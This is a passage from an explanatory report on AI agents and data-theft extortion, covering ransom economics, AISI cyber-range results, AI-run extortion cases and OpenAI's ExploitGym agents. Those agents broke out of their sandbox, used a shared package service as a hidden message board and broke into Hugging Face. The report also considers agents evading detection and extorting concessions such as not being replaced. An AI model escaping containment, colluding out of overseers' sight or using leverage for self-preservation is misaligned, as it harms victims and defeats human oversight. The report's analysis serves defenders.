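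If the talks fail, the gang publishes the files on a web page it runs, called a leak site. Google counted 7,784 posts on such sites in 2025, 48% more than the year before. The rise is poor evidence of more thefts, because gangs typically post only the victims who refuse to negotiate or break off talks. The number therefore goes up when fewer victims pay. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. If that count relies on leak sites, the same caution applies.

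Some gangs also apply pressure outside the negotiation by contacting employees and customers, leaking material to journalists, or making false emergency calls about an employee. Unit 42 recorded harassment in 10% of its extortion cases in 2025.

### How many victims pay

Coveware found that the share of victims who paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest it has recorded. The rate was 15% among victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, which Coveware treats as normal variation, and nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment.

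The amounts are much less stable:

| Coveware's cases | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median payment | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Average payment | $1,880,612 | $1,025,278 |

The median payment nearly tripled in the same quarter that the average almost halved. So few victims pay that a handful of settlements can move either figure. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the high spring average to a few unusually large payments over stolen data, and identifies the Silent Ransom Group's campaign against law firms as a major cause.

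Leaked records from the Silent Ransom Group suggest that law firms pay far more than other victims. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, reports that the gang allegedly took $207 million from 27 firms in six months, or about $7.7 million each. Nobody has verified the total, and the gang may have exaggerated it, but the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis matched cryptocurrency addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group. Even if the true total is only half that, the average firm paid about twice the highest average payment Coveware has recently reported.

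Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found much greater willingness to pay, with 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paying the ransom. These companies needed their systems back, which is a stronger reason to pay than a promise to keep stolen data private. Coveware's clients had also hired a specialist that normally advises against paying, and Veeam cautions that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. Coveware's 15% is the closer comparison for an AI agent that steals data and encrypts nothing, but it is based on how companies respond to criminal gangs.

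### What gives a thief leverage

Stolen data gives a thief leverage when four conditions hold:

1. Publication would hurt the victim.
2. The thief can prove possession of the data.
3. The victim believes that the thief would carry out the threat.
4. Paying makes publication less likely.

A payment cannot undo the theft, so the harm it prevents has to come from publication. Unit 42 puts the average cost of data-theft extortion at $5.08 million and argues that regulatory penalties are severe enough to compel companies to pay. Coveware disagrees, because paying rarely removes the duty to notify regulators and the people affected. Coveware's argument is stronger. A company generally owes those notifications once its data is stolen, so it bears much of the cost whether or not it pays. The exception is a company that hopes to keep the theft secret, as a law firm might if its clients' confidential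 information were stolen.

Possession is the easiest condition to meet, since the thief has the files. Whether the victim believes the threat depends more on who makes it. A gang with a leak site loses little by publishing, and doing so shows later victims what happens if they refuse to pay. A thief who will never extort anyone again has less to gain from publishing, although Nickolas Sharp did publish some of Ubiquiti's files after the company refused. Lone attackers and small groups made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, warns that they may be improvising or overstating what they hold, and that responders have little history to predict their behaviour from.

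The last condition requires the victim to expect that the thief will carry out the threat if refused and keep any promises if paid. Unit 42 found that attackers kept their promises in 68% of the 2025 cases in which they made one. This is limited reassurance, because the figure combines promises to hand over a decryption key, which the victim can test at once, with promises to delete data, which the victim cannot check.

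### When payment did not end the threat

In February 2024, attackers stole patient data from Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled nearly 40% of American medical claims, and locked its systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the company had paid $22 million in Bitcoin. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reports that he made the payment to protect the data.

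A second gang, RansomHub, then sought another ransom. On 15 April it published several files containing patients' personal information, according to a letter released by the Senate health committee (HELP, 2024). A week later UnitedHealth Group (2024) said that 22 screenshots, allegedly of stolen files, had been on the dark web for about a week and that no further patient data had appeared. *What We Learned*, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reproduces an exchange in which Witty said he could not rule out that the hackers had kept copies. He guessed that the stolen data covered "maybe a third" of Americans.

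UnitedHealth's $22 million payment did not end the demands. It may have prevented a much larger release, since 22 screenshots are a tiny part of what the attackers took, but nobody outside the gangs can know.

When police raided the LockBit gang, also in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. Many lawyers and incident responders had advised paying, reasoning that a gang with a business to protect would keep its word. The evidence seemed to support them for a long time, because no one outside a gang can tell whether it has kept the data until someone publishes it or searches the gang's computers. The discovery has changed how victims bargain. In the leaked Silent Ransom chats, one law firm offered $1 million but cited LockBit and asked for proof that Silent Ransom would destroy every copy.

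A gang that intends to delete stolen data may still fail to keep it from spreading. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company. After reportedly receiving a payment, Icarus said it was taking steps to delete them. Veeam describes reports that someone then compromised Icarus itself, and another group posted what appeared to be the same data with a new demand. The Silent Ransom leak did similar damage by naming several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

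### The victim's sum

A victim can express these doubts as a calculation. Leaving everything else aside, the most that a payment is worth is the loss from publication multiplied by how much paying reduces its probability:

highest worthwhile payment = loss × (chance of publication after refusing − chance after paying)

Suppose, for illustration, that publication would cost a company $10 million, and that the chance of publication is 80% if the company refuses to pay and 30% if it pays. Paying is then worth at most $10 million × 0.5, or $5 million. If the chance after paying is instead 70%, paying is worth at most $1 million. Unit 42's median opening demand of $1.5 million falls between the two, so the company should be willing to pay it in the first case and refuse in the second, although the data and the harm are the same. A company that took Unit 42's 68% at face value would put the chance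 after paying at about 32%, close to the first case. The LockBit discovery is a good reason to assume a higher chance.

This calculation leaves out the law, which may forbid paying a group under sanctions. It also leaves out the effect on later attacks, since a payment finances the next one and shows that the company will pay. In the $1 million case, adding a one-in-four chance of having to pay the same amount again would lower the most the company should pay the first time to $800,000.

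Veeam accepts that paying may still reduce the risk of release in the short or medium term, so a company in the middle of a merger might pay to keep its data private for a few months. Victims also may not weigh the decision calmly. Coveware finds that companies facing extortion for the first time are strongly inclined to avoid a loss, which would lead some to pay more than a calm assessment would justify.

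### What an agent would need besides the data

An AI agent that had copied a company's files would still need a way to send its demand, a way to receive something in return, and a victim who believed it.

Sending the demand is the smallest obstacle for an AI agent, since many office agents can already send email. Writing it isn't much of an obstacle either. Unit 42 describes a novice who stole sensitive data without a plan for the extortion, then asked a language model to write one with deadlines and pressure tactics. He recorded a video of himself in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script from a screen. Sadayappan and colleagues report that some ransomware services now advertise AI chat tools to help with negotiations. People made the demands in these examples, and a later section covers attacks in which agents did more of the work.

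To extort money, an agent needs an account or cryptocurrency wallet that it controls and some way to use the money. It needs neither to extort a concession, such as a promise not to replace the model. But a company can go back on a concession once it no longer fears the threat, whereas it would struggle to recover a cryptocurrency payment.

An agent would probably find it hardest to make the company believe its threat. It has no leak site and no history of publishing stolen data or keeping quiet, so it is in a weaker position than the lone attackers Umerley describes. The company might take the message for a malfunction, or for a person hiding behind the software. If the data were still inside its network, the company could shut the agent down and lose nothing by refusing. Umerley's advice on lone attackers, which is to validate samples, test claims and avoid overreacting to deadlines, would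 apply equally well to a demand from an agent.

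## What cyber evaluations show agents can do

Researchers have tested AI agents' ability to break into a company's network and reach its data far more thoroughly than their ability to get paid for the theft. Most of this testing takes place on cyber ranges, where evaluators give an agent an attack to carry out and record how far it gets. During 2026, agents went from occasionally succeeding against a weak network to succeeding in every completed run against a much stronger one. Neither network had human defenders trying to stop the agents, so the results are limited evidence of whether agents could steal data from a real company.

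### How a range test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds its cyber ranges from simulated computers, services and weaknesses that together form a chain of attack. Its tests begin just after an attacker has gained access to the network. The agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it on its own over many steps.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of these ranges, The Last Ones, in which the agent's objective is to exfiltrate sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent has to survey the network, steal logins and move from one machine to the next. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps and grouped them into nine milestones, so an agent earns credit for its progress even if it never reaches the database. An agent that finishes has completed the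 first three links of the extortion chain (access, collection and transfer out), although no defender was trying to stop the transfer.

Evaluators also limit how many tokens the model can read and write. An attempt on The Last Ones can use up to 100 million. AISI found that scores were still rising at that limit, so an agent that fails might succeed with more tokens.

Ranges are harder than older tests, which set one self-contained puzzle at a time. *CyScenarioBench*, from the testing company Irregular, explains that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Stealing data from a company usually requires an agent to do both.

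The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. A high score therefore means the agent can find a way through the network, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

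A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which solved both ranges. Its improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten, is small enough to be chance. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* places these results in a longer trend. AISI estimates how long each of its single-task puzzles would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The estimates are rough, partly because the puzzle set included only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed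 all six every time, so the puzzles had become too easy to measure the best models.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders followed many recommended defensive practices and planted no route for the agent to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they wanted to know whether a model could find a way in that they had not thought of.

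The models started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the company's research division and gave them no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
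|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get 12 out of 12 about one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Even a 78% success rate would be a large advance on the spring results, and this target was harder. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

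Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the models succeeding by forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It suggests that a company cannot assume its network is safe just because it lacks the weaknesses that attackers already know how to use.

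GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Unit 42 found that extortion victims who paid in 2025 paid a median of $500,000, more than 1,000 times either model's median cost, so an attacker with access to such a model could afford many failed runs.

### The conditions behind the Zero Energy result

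AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still gets through. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

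Safeguards on a company's own service also don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber skill, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in skill. If the lag stays under a year, criminals could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, before the end of 2027.

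A network configuration error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. The agents were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let them reach protected internal services directly. The result is therefore weaker evidence about attackers who start outside the network. The error matters less for an agent that a company has installed itself, because that agent is already inside.

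The network differed from a real one in other ways. Its machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off one built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. Some of these differences may have made the attack harder, because a real company's network is full of old systems and forgotten accounts, and Zero Energy had none for the agents to exploit.

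Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but it did not stop either Astra model in any completed run. No security team was watching the alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can get past automated defences when nobody follows up, at least with one important protection missing.

The NCSC took the result seriously despite these conditions. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

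### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI grades its models' cyber capability under a set of safety rules called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish when given only a general goal.

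OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch in November, and AISI concluded that the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. The Zero Energy range closely matches the second definition, because the agents were given only an objective and had to devise much of the attack themselves.

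In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right if Irregular's "fully hardened" targets were better defended than Zero Energy, which had missing updates and a configuration error. The disagreement matters most to the few organisations with excellent defences, and an ordinary company would be unwise to assume it is one of them.

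A Critical rating measures a model's ability to attack systems. Neither definition covers staying hidden, choosing valuable data or making a demand. A model well below Critical can also be dangerous if it has an employee's access. In DTEX's demonstration, Claude Cowork needed no hacking skill because the employee had already logged in. A lower cyber rating should therefore be little reassurance to a company that gives an agent access to its customer records.

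### Whether a defender would have noticed

The lack of defenders in these tests is closer to real conditions than it may seem. The median victim in Mandiant's 2025 data took 14 days to detect an intruder, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have finished on the first day.

The comparison is not quite fair, because human intruders try to avoid attention and the agents in these tests had little reason to. An agent that tries one approach after another may succeed in a cyber range but set off dozens of alarms in a company's network. But it might be quieter if it had a reason to be, so these tests are an uncertain guide to how noisy it would be in a real attack.

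Irregular's results suggest that agents are worse at evading defences than at attacking. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85%. Its evasion score was 52%, up from 51%. These results cover only two models from one developer, and an average score on test challenges does not measure the chance of escaping notice in a real network. Still, evasion improved less than the other skills, which is encouraging for defenders.

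*Autonomous Adversary* (May 2026) found that attack agents left many of the traces that standard security products look for. The researchers did not measure which of these traces would produce a confident alert, but they named that as the next step. They also found that fully autonomous agents were often unreliable, particularly in handling logins, and recommended keeping human experts in charge. The Zero Energy runs show that the finding about reliability no longer holds for the strongest models, but the question about alerts is still important.

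Some researchers now include defenders in their evaluations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares how an attacking agent performs with and without AI agents defending the network. The attacker's task runs from the first survey of the network to exfiltration. This design is better for judging data theft than one without defenders, because a defender who intervenes before the transfer can still prevent the breach. However, a human security team may be slower than AI defenders but knows what normal work at the company looks like, so AI defenders are not a substitute for one.

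RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. RAND observed one AI model building on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper for the attacker. The scores in AISI's series don't reflect this because they measure what each model achieves alone.

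AISI got one unplanned piece of evidence about detection on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

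In that case, a real security team caught real agents by their outgoing traffic. This is encouraging for companies that monitor such traffic, but a single success does not show how often monitoring works. The hour is also counted from the discovery, not from the first transfer. A government laboratory that tests hacking agents probably watches its traffic more closely than most companies do, and even there the agents had acted against outsiders before anyone stopped them. In the same month, OpenAI's agents stole data from Hugging Face during a different cyber evaluation, ExploitGym.

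### What changes when the agent has an employee's access

An agent with employee-level access can skip most of the steps that a cyber range tests. A security team that responds within a few hours might interrupt a 15-hour attack like the one on Zero Energy, but not a theft as quick as DTEX's test jobs.

Fewer steps also mean fewer chances for someone to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a theft has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on in time, and that the steps are independent:

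chance of finishing undetected = 0.95^(number of steps)

If each step of an attack had an independent 5% chance of being detected, a 32-step attack, as long as The Last Ones, would finish undetected about 19% of the time, and a five-step theft about 77% of the time. The 5% is an invented figure, and real alarms are not independent. The figure may be too high for an agent that is reading files it has permission to read, because each step would look like ordinary work. A company with such an agent has fewer steps in which to catch a theft, so each check has to be better.

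Hacking skill still matters for an agent that is already inside a network, because it could let the agent reach data its account isn't allowed to open. The usual advice to fit an agent's access to its role works only if the network enforces the limit. The agents on Zero Energy started with no login and took control of the research division's machines. If a company's sales assistant ran on a model with that ability, and the model used it, the account's permissions would restrict the assistant much less than they appear to.

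Safeguards might prevent this, since the model should refuse an employee who asks it to break into another department's systems. They help less when the request involves no hacking. Many honest employees need an assistant to collect customer contracts into a folder, so how often a model refuses cyber jailbreaks is a poor guide to whether it would refuse that request from a thief. It is also unclear how well training a model to refuse harmful requests would restrain it if it came to pursue its own aims.

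Completing a range also requires more than extortion does. Mythos Preview failed to finish The Last Ones in 7 of its 10 attempts in April, but a real intruder who did not reach the final database might already have found files worth threatening to publish. Cameron Curry had the payroll data and did not need control of Brightly's network. For extortion, the average number of steps completed may be as informative as the number of full successes.

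In another respect the tests make the task too easy, because evaluators choose the target. The objective in The Last Ones is a protected database, and in Zero Energy it was control of machines, with no search for valuable data. A thief has to work out which of a company's thousands of documents would be most damaging if made public. Language models would probably do this well, because they read quickly and know a lot about business and law, but AISI's scores provide no direct evidence of it. The scores also don't cover anything after the transfer, including proving possession of the data, making a credible threat and negotiating.

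All of these agents were following instructions to attack, so their scores don't indicate whether a misaligned model would attempt a theft without being told to.

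## Extortion attacks in which AI agents did the work

Criminals have attacked real victims by giving AI agents much the same instructions as the evaluators did. Anthropic and the cloud-security company Sysdig have each described one such attacker in enough detail to show what the person did and what the agent did. In Anthropic's case, the agent stole data and wrote demands that victims could have paid. The agent Sysdig described broke in quickly, but the ransom note it left gave the victim no good reason to pay.

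### Seventeen victims in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, whom the company tracks as GTG-2002, who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal did not encrypt the victims' files. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

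The person mainly contributed a file of standing instructions that the agent consulted throughout. It contained preferred methods, a way of ranking targets, and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The cover story presumably helped get the model to do things it should have refused.

Within those instructions, the agent decided how to enter networks and which data to take. It checked thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected logins and extracted records. The stolen data included bank details, patient information, social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents.

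The agent then read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their own figures and threatened penalties specific to their industries. It also drew up "profit plans" with alternatives such as selling the data or extorting the individuals named in it. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay.

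This case offers some evidence on whether an agent can pick out the data that would hurt a victim most, which cyber ranges do not test. It does not show how well the agent chose, because Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid, and the ransom notes it published are simulations. Threats to tell regulators were also weaker than they sounded, since a company usually has to report a breach to regulators itself.

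Even so, at least one organisation could well have paid. If all 17 had received a demand and each had an independent 15% chance of paying, which is Coveware's payment rate when data is stolen but not encrypted, the chance of at least one payment would have been about 94%. An unknown criminal without a leak site should expect a lower rate, but even at 5% the chance would have been about 58%.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might have taken a team, according to OODA Loop. The report describes the agent's role during the break-ins slightly more modestly, as real-time support and guidance, which implies that a person was still closely involved.

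Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier (a program that recognises this type of activity) and shared technical details with partners. Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the campaign. After the ban, the criminal still had the stolen data and could pursue the demands by hand. A ban would have been impossible if the criminal had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

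### JadePuffer's break-in and its faulty ransom note

Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, believes his team recorded the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. The attack took place in late June 2026. Clark (2026) calls the attacker JADEPUFFER.

The agent entered an internet-facing server through a publicly known flaw and searched it for passwords and keys. Its real target was a separate database server, where it encrypted all 1,342 records holding the settings for the victim's applications, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

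During the attack, the agent ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code. When it could not log in to an account it had created, it took 31 seconds to diagnose the problem and send a working fix. Clark argues that a person would have taken much longer. He also points to plain-language comments in the code, in which the agent explained its choice of targets. People rarely annotate throwaway code, so the case that a model wrote it is strong.

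The agent handled the extortion much less competently. It generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

The payment address was probably wrong as well. It is the standard example of its type in Bitcoin's developer documentation, which language models will have seen many times in training. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin and is now empty. Clark leaves open whether the model reproduced the address from memory or the operator supplied it. It seems unlikely that the operator controls the wallet used in the documentation, so any ransom sent there would probably have gone to a stranger.

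The contact address in the note seems to have been real, because the attacker used it again in July. A victim who wrote to it might have received a different payment address, so the attacker could still have made money. But a victim who first asked for one decrypted record as proof would have found that the attacker could not produce one.

It is also doubtful that the attacker had stolen anything to publish. According to a comment in the agent's code, the databases were "already backed up" to another server, but Clark found no evidence of that. He was less careful when he spoke to CyberScoop and referred to a server "used for the stolen data". If no copy existed, the agent destroyed the only data the attacker could have threatened to release.

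### What the person supplied

A few days after Sysdig published its report, Clark clarified that the attack had needed more human help than "end-to-end" suggests. He says in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim.

The agent also had an administrator's login for the database server, but Sysdig did not see it obtain that login from the victim's systems. Clark's original report describes the login's origin as unknown. CyberScoop interprets this as a sign that a person had obtained the login in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which reposts the opening of a TechCrunch article, states that explanation as fact.

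HSToday argues that none of this contradicts Sysdig's claim, because the agent still carried out the technical work. That is a fair point, but extortion starts with access, and a person had apparently provided it for the server that mattered. This makes JadePuffer more like an office agent than the publicity suggests, since both start with a valid login.

The whole account also comes from one company, Sysdig, as Brandefense (2026), another security vendor, points out in its analysis of the case. Sysdig sells protection for the kind of systems that JadePuffer attacked, and it has not named the victim. Other specialists can assess the technical claims because Sysdig published extracts of the agent's code with exact timings, but they cannot check who directed the agent or whether anybody paid.

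### The second attempt

The operator soon corrected the mistakes. Clark (2026) reported on 20 July, in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, that the attacker had returned to the same internet-facing server with purpose-built ransomware. The new program stores its encryption key in a form that only the attacker can unlock, so a victim who paid could in principle get the files back. Its ransom note contains no Bitcoin address and tells victims to write for payment instructions.

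The program targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models. Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's customised model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. The program cannot send data out, and Clark again found no evidence of theft, so the attacker's only leverage was the locked files.

The agent still had to improvise when its first attempt to fetch the ransomware failed, and it built another way to deliver the program in under six minutes. But the encryption and the ransom note now came from a finished tool, and the operator seems to have made the extortion workable by leaving less of it to the agent.

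After the June attack, ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, judged that autonomous agents were likely to produce broken extortion demands. That was reasonable given the first ransom note, but the July attack makes it much less reassuring, because a person can prepare the parts that an agent gets wrong and reuse them against every later victim.

Sysdig may have been able to watch both attacks because the first server was a decoy built to record attackers. Clark does not call it a decoy, but he mentions text planted for the intruder to read and a file captured inside a "jail", which suggests it was one. If so, the July attack may have harmed nobody. In June, the agent damaged a separate database server, which Clark describes as the victim's production system.

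### Faster and cheaper attacks in autumn 2026

In August 2026 a developer released Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools, so criminals no longer had to build agents like these themselves. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex by November. The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the program, but copies continued to circulate.

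The FBI says that some Artex users went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Human gangs had already moved about as quickly in Unit 42's fastest cases. The FBI also warns that Artex lets people with minimal expertise pursue several complex targets at once, which matters more than the speed because it changes who can attack and how often.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked increase since September in attacks using programs of this type. Such programs work faster than unaided human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. However, they exploit no new weaknesses and give attackers no ability they could not already get elsewhere.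 The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

The agency also found these attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warned that later tools might be quieter. This is some of the first field evidence on how easily attacks by AI agents can be detected, which tests on cyber ranges did not settle. The finding applies mainly to outsiders' agents, since an agent with an employee's login does not have to search for a way in.

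*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruders a foothold that agents or people could use later. Neither article describes a ransom demand. A foothold can lead to extortion weeks later, so it is too early to conclude that these attacks ended with the break-in.

The October attack on the European Commission caused considerable disruption without a known ransom demand. It reportedly disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than 10 days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The Commission had itself taken several services offline as a precaution. Politico reported that the attackers had used Artex. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff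 broadly and did not know of any ransom demand. The investigation was still open.

### Where the agents succeeded and failed

| | GTG-2002, 2025 | JadePuffer, June 2026 | JadePuffer, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's part | Standing instructions and cover story | Victim, servers, probably the database login | Prepared ransomware |
| Agent's part | Break-ins, choice of data, ransom amounts and notes | Break-in, encryption, deletion, ransom note | Break-in and delivery of the ransomware |
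| Data taken | Medical, financial, personal and defence records | Passwords and keys; no proof of more | Passwords and keys; no proof of more |
| Could money have followed? | Yes | Only through the contact address, and the victim would have gained nothing | Yes, unless the server was a decoy |

The agents were strongest at breaking in and collecting data, plausibly because mistakes in those steps show up immediately. A failed login produces an error at once, and an agent can keep trying until the error disappears, as in JadePuffer's 31-second correction. Extortion gives no such feedback. If an agent fails to save a key or writes down a stranger's wallet address, no error appears, and the mistake becomes apparent only when a victim tries to pay. An agent therefore has to plan ahead to get these steps right, because it can't rely on retrying.

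Stealing data and threatening to publish it leaves less room for this kind of mistake than encrypting it, because there is no key to lose. GTG-2002's agent collected the data and wrote specific demands with deadlines, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that those demands were defective. The data also reached the criminal. This case is the better guide to what an agent with employee-level access could do if a person told it to extort the company.

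An operator also loses little when an attempt fails, so they can correct an unreliable agent and try again. The June version of JadePuffer would probably have collected nothing from any victim who asked for proof, but the operator replaced it in less than three weeks.

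## The July 2026 theft from Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents stole data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, which were all started by a person, no one had told the agents to attack the company. They broke out of their test environment, broke into Hugging Face, and copied private code and test files, but made no demands.

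### A test without direct internet access

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

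Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because not every weakness in a program can be exploited. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%) in many attempts.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. Agents could install software through an internal service that fetched packages for them. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

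Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all shared the package service and found ways to use it as a message board and a route to the internet. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### The intrusion and the stolen data

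The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material about the test. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' working logins exposed on the public web and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read internal data from one of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join, and about 700 eventually took part. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

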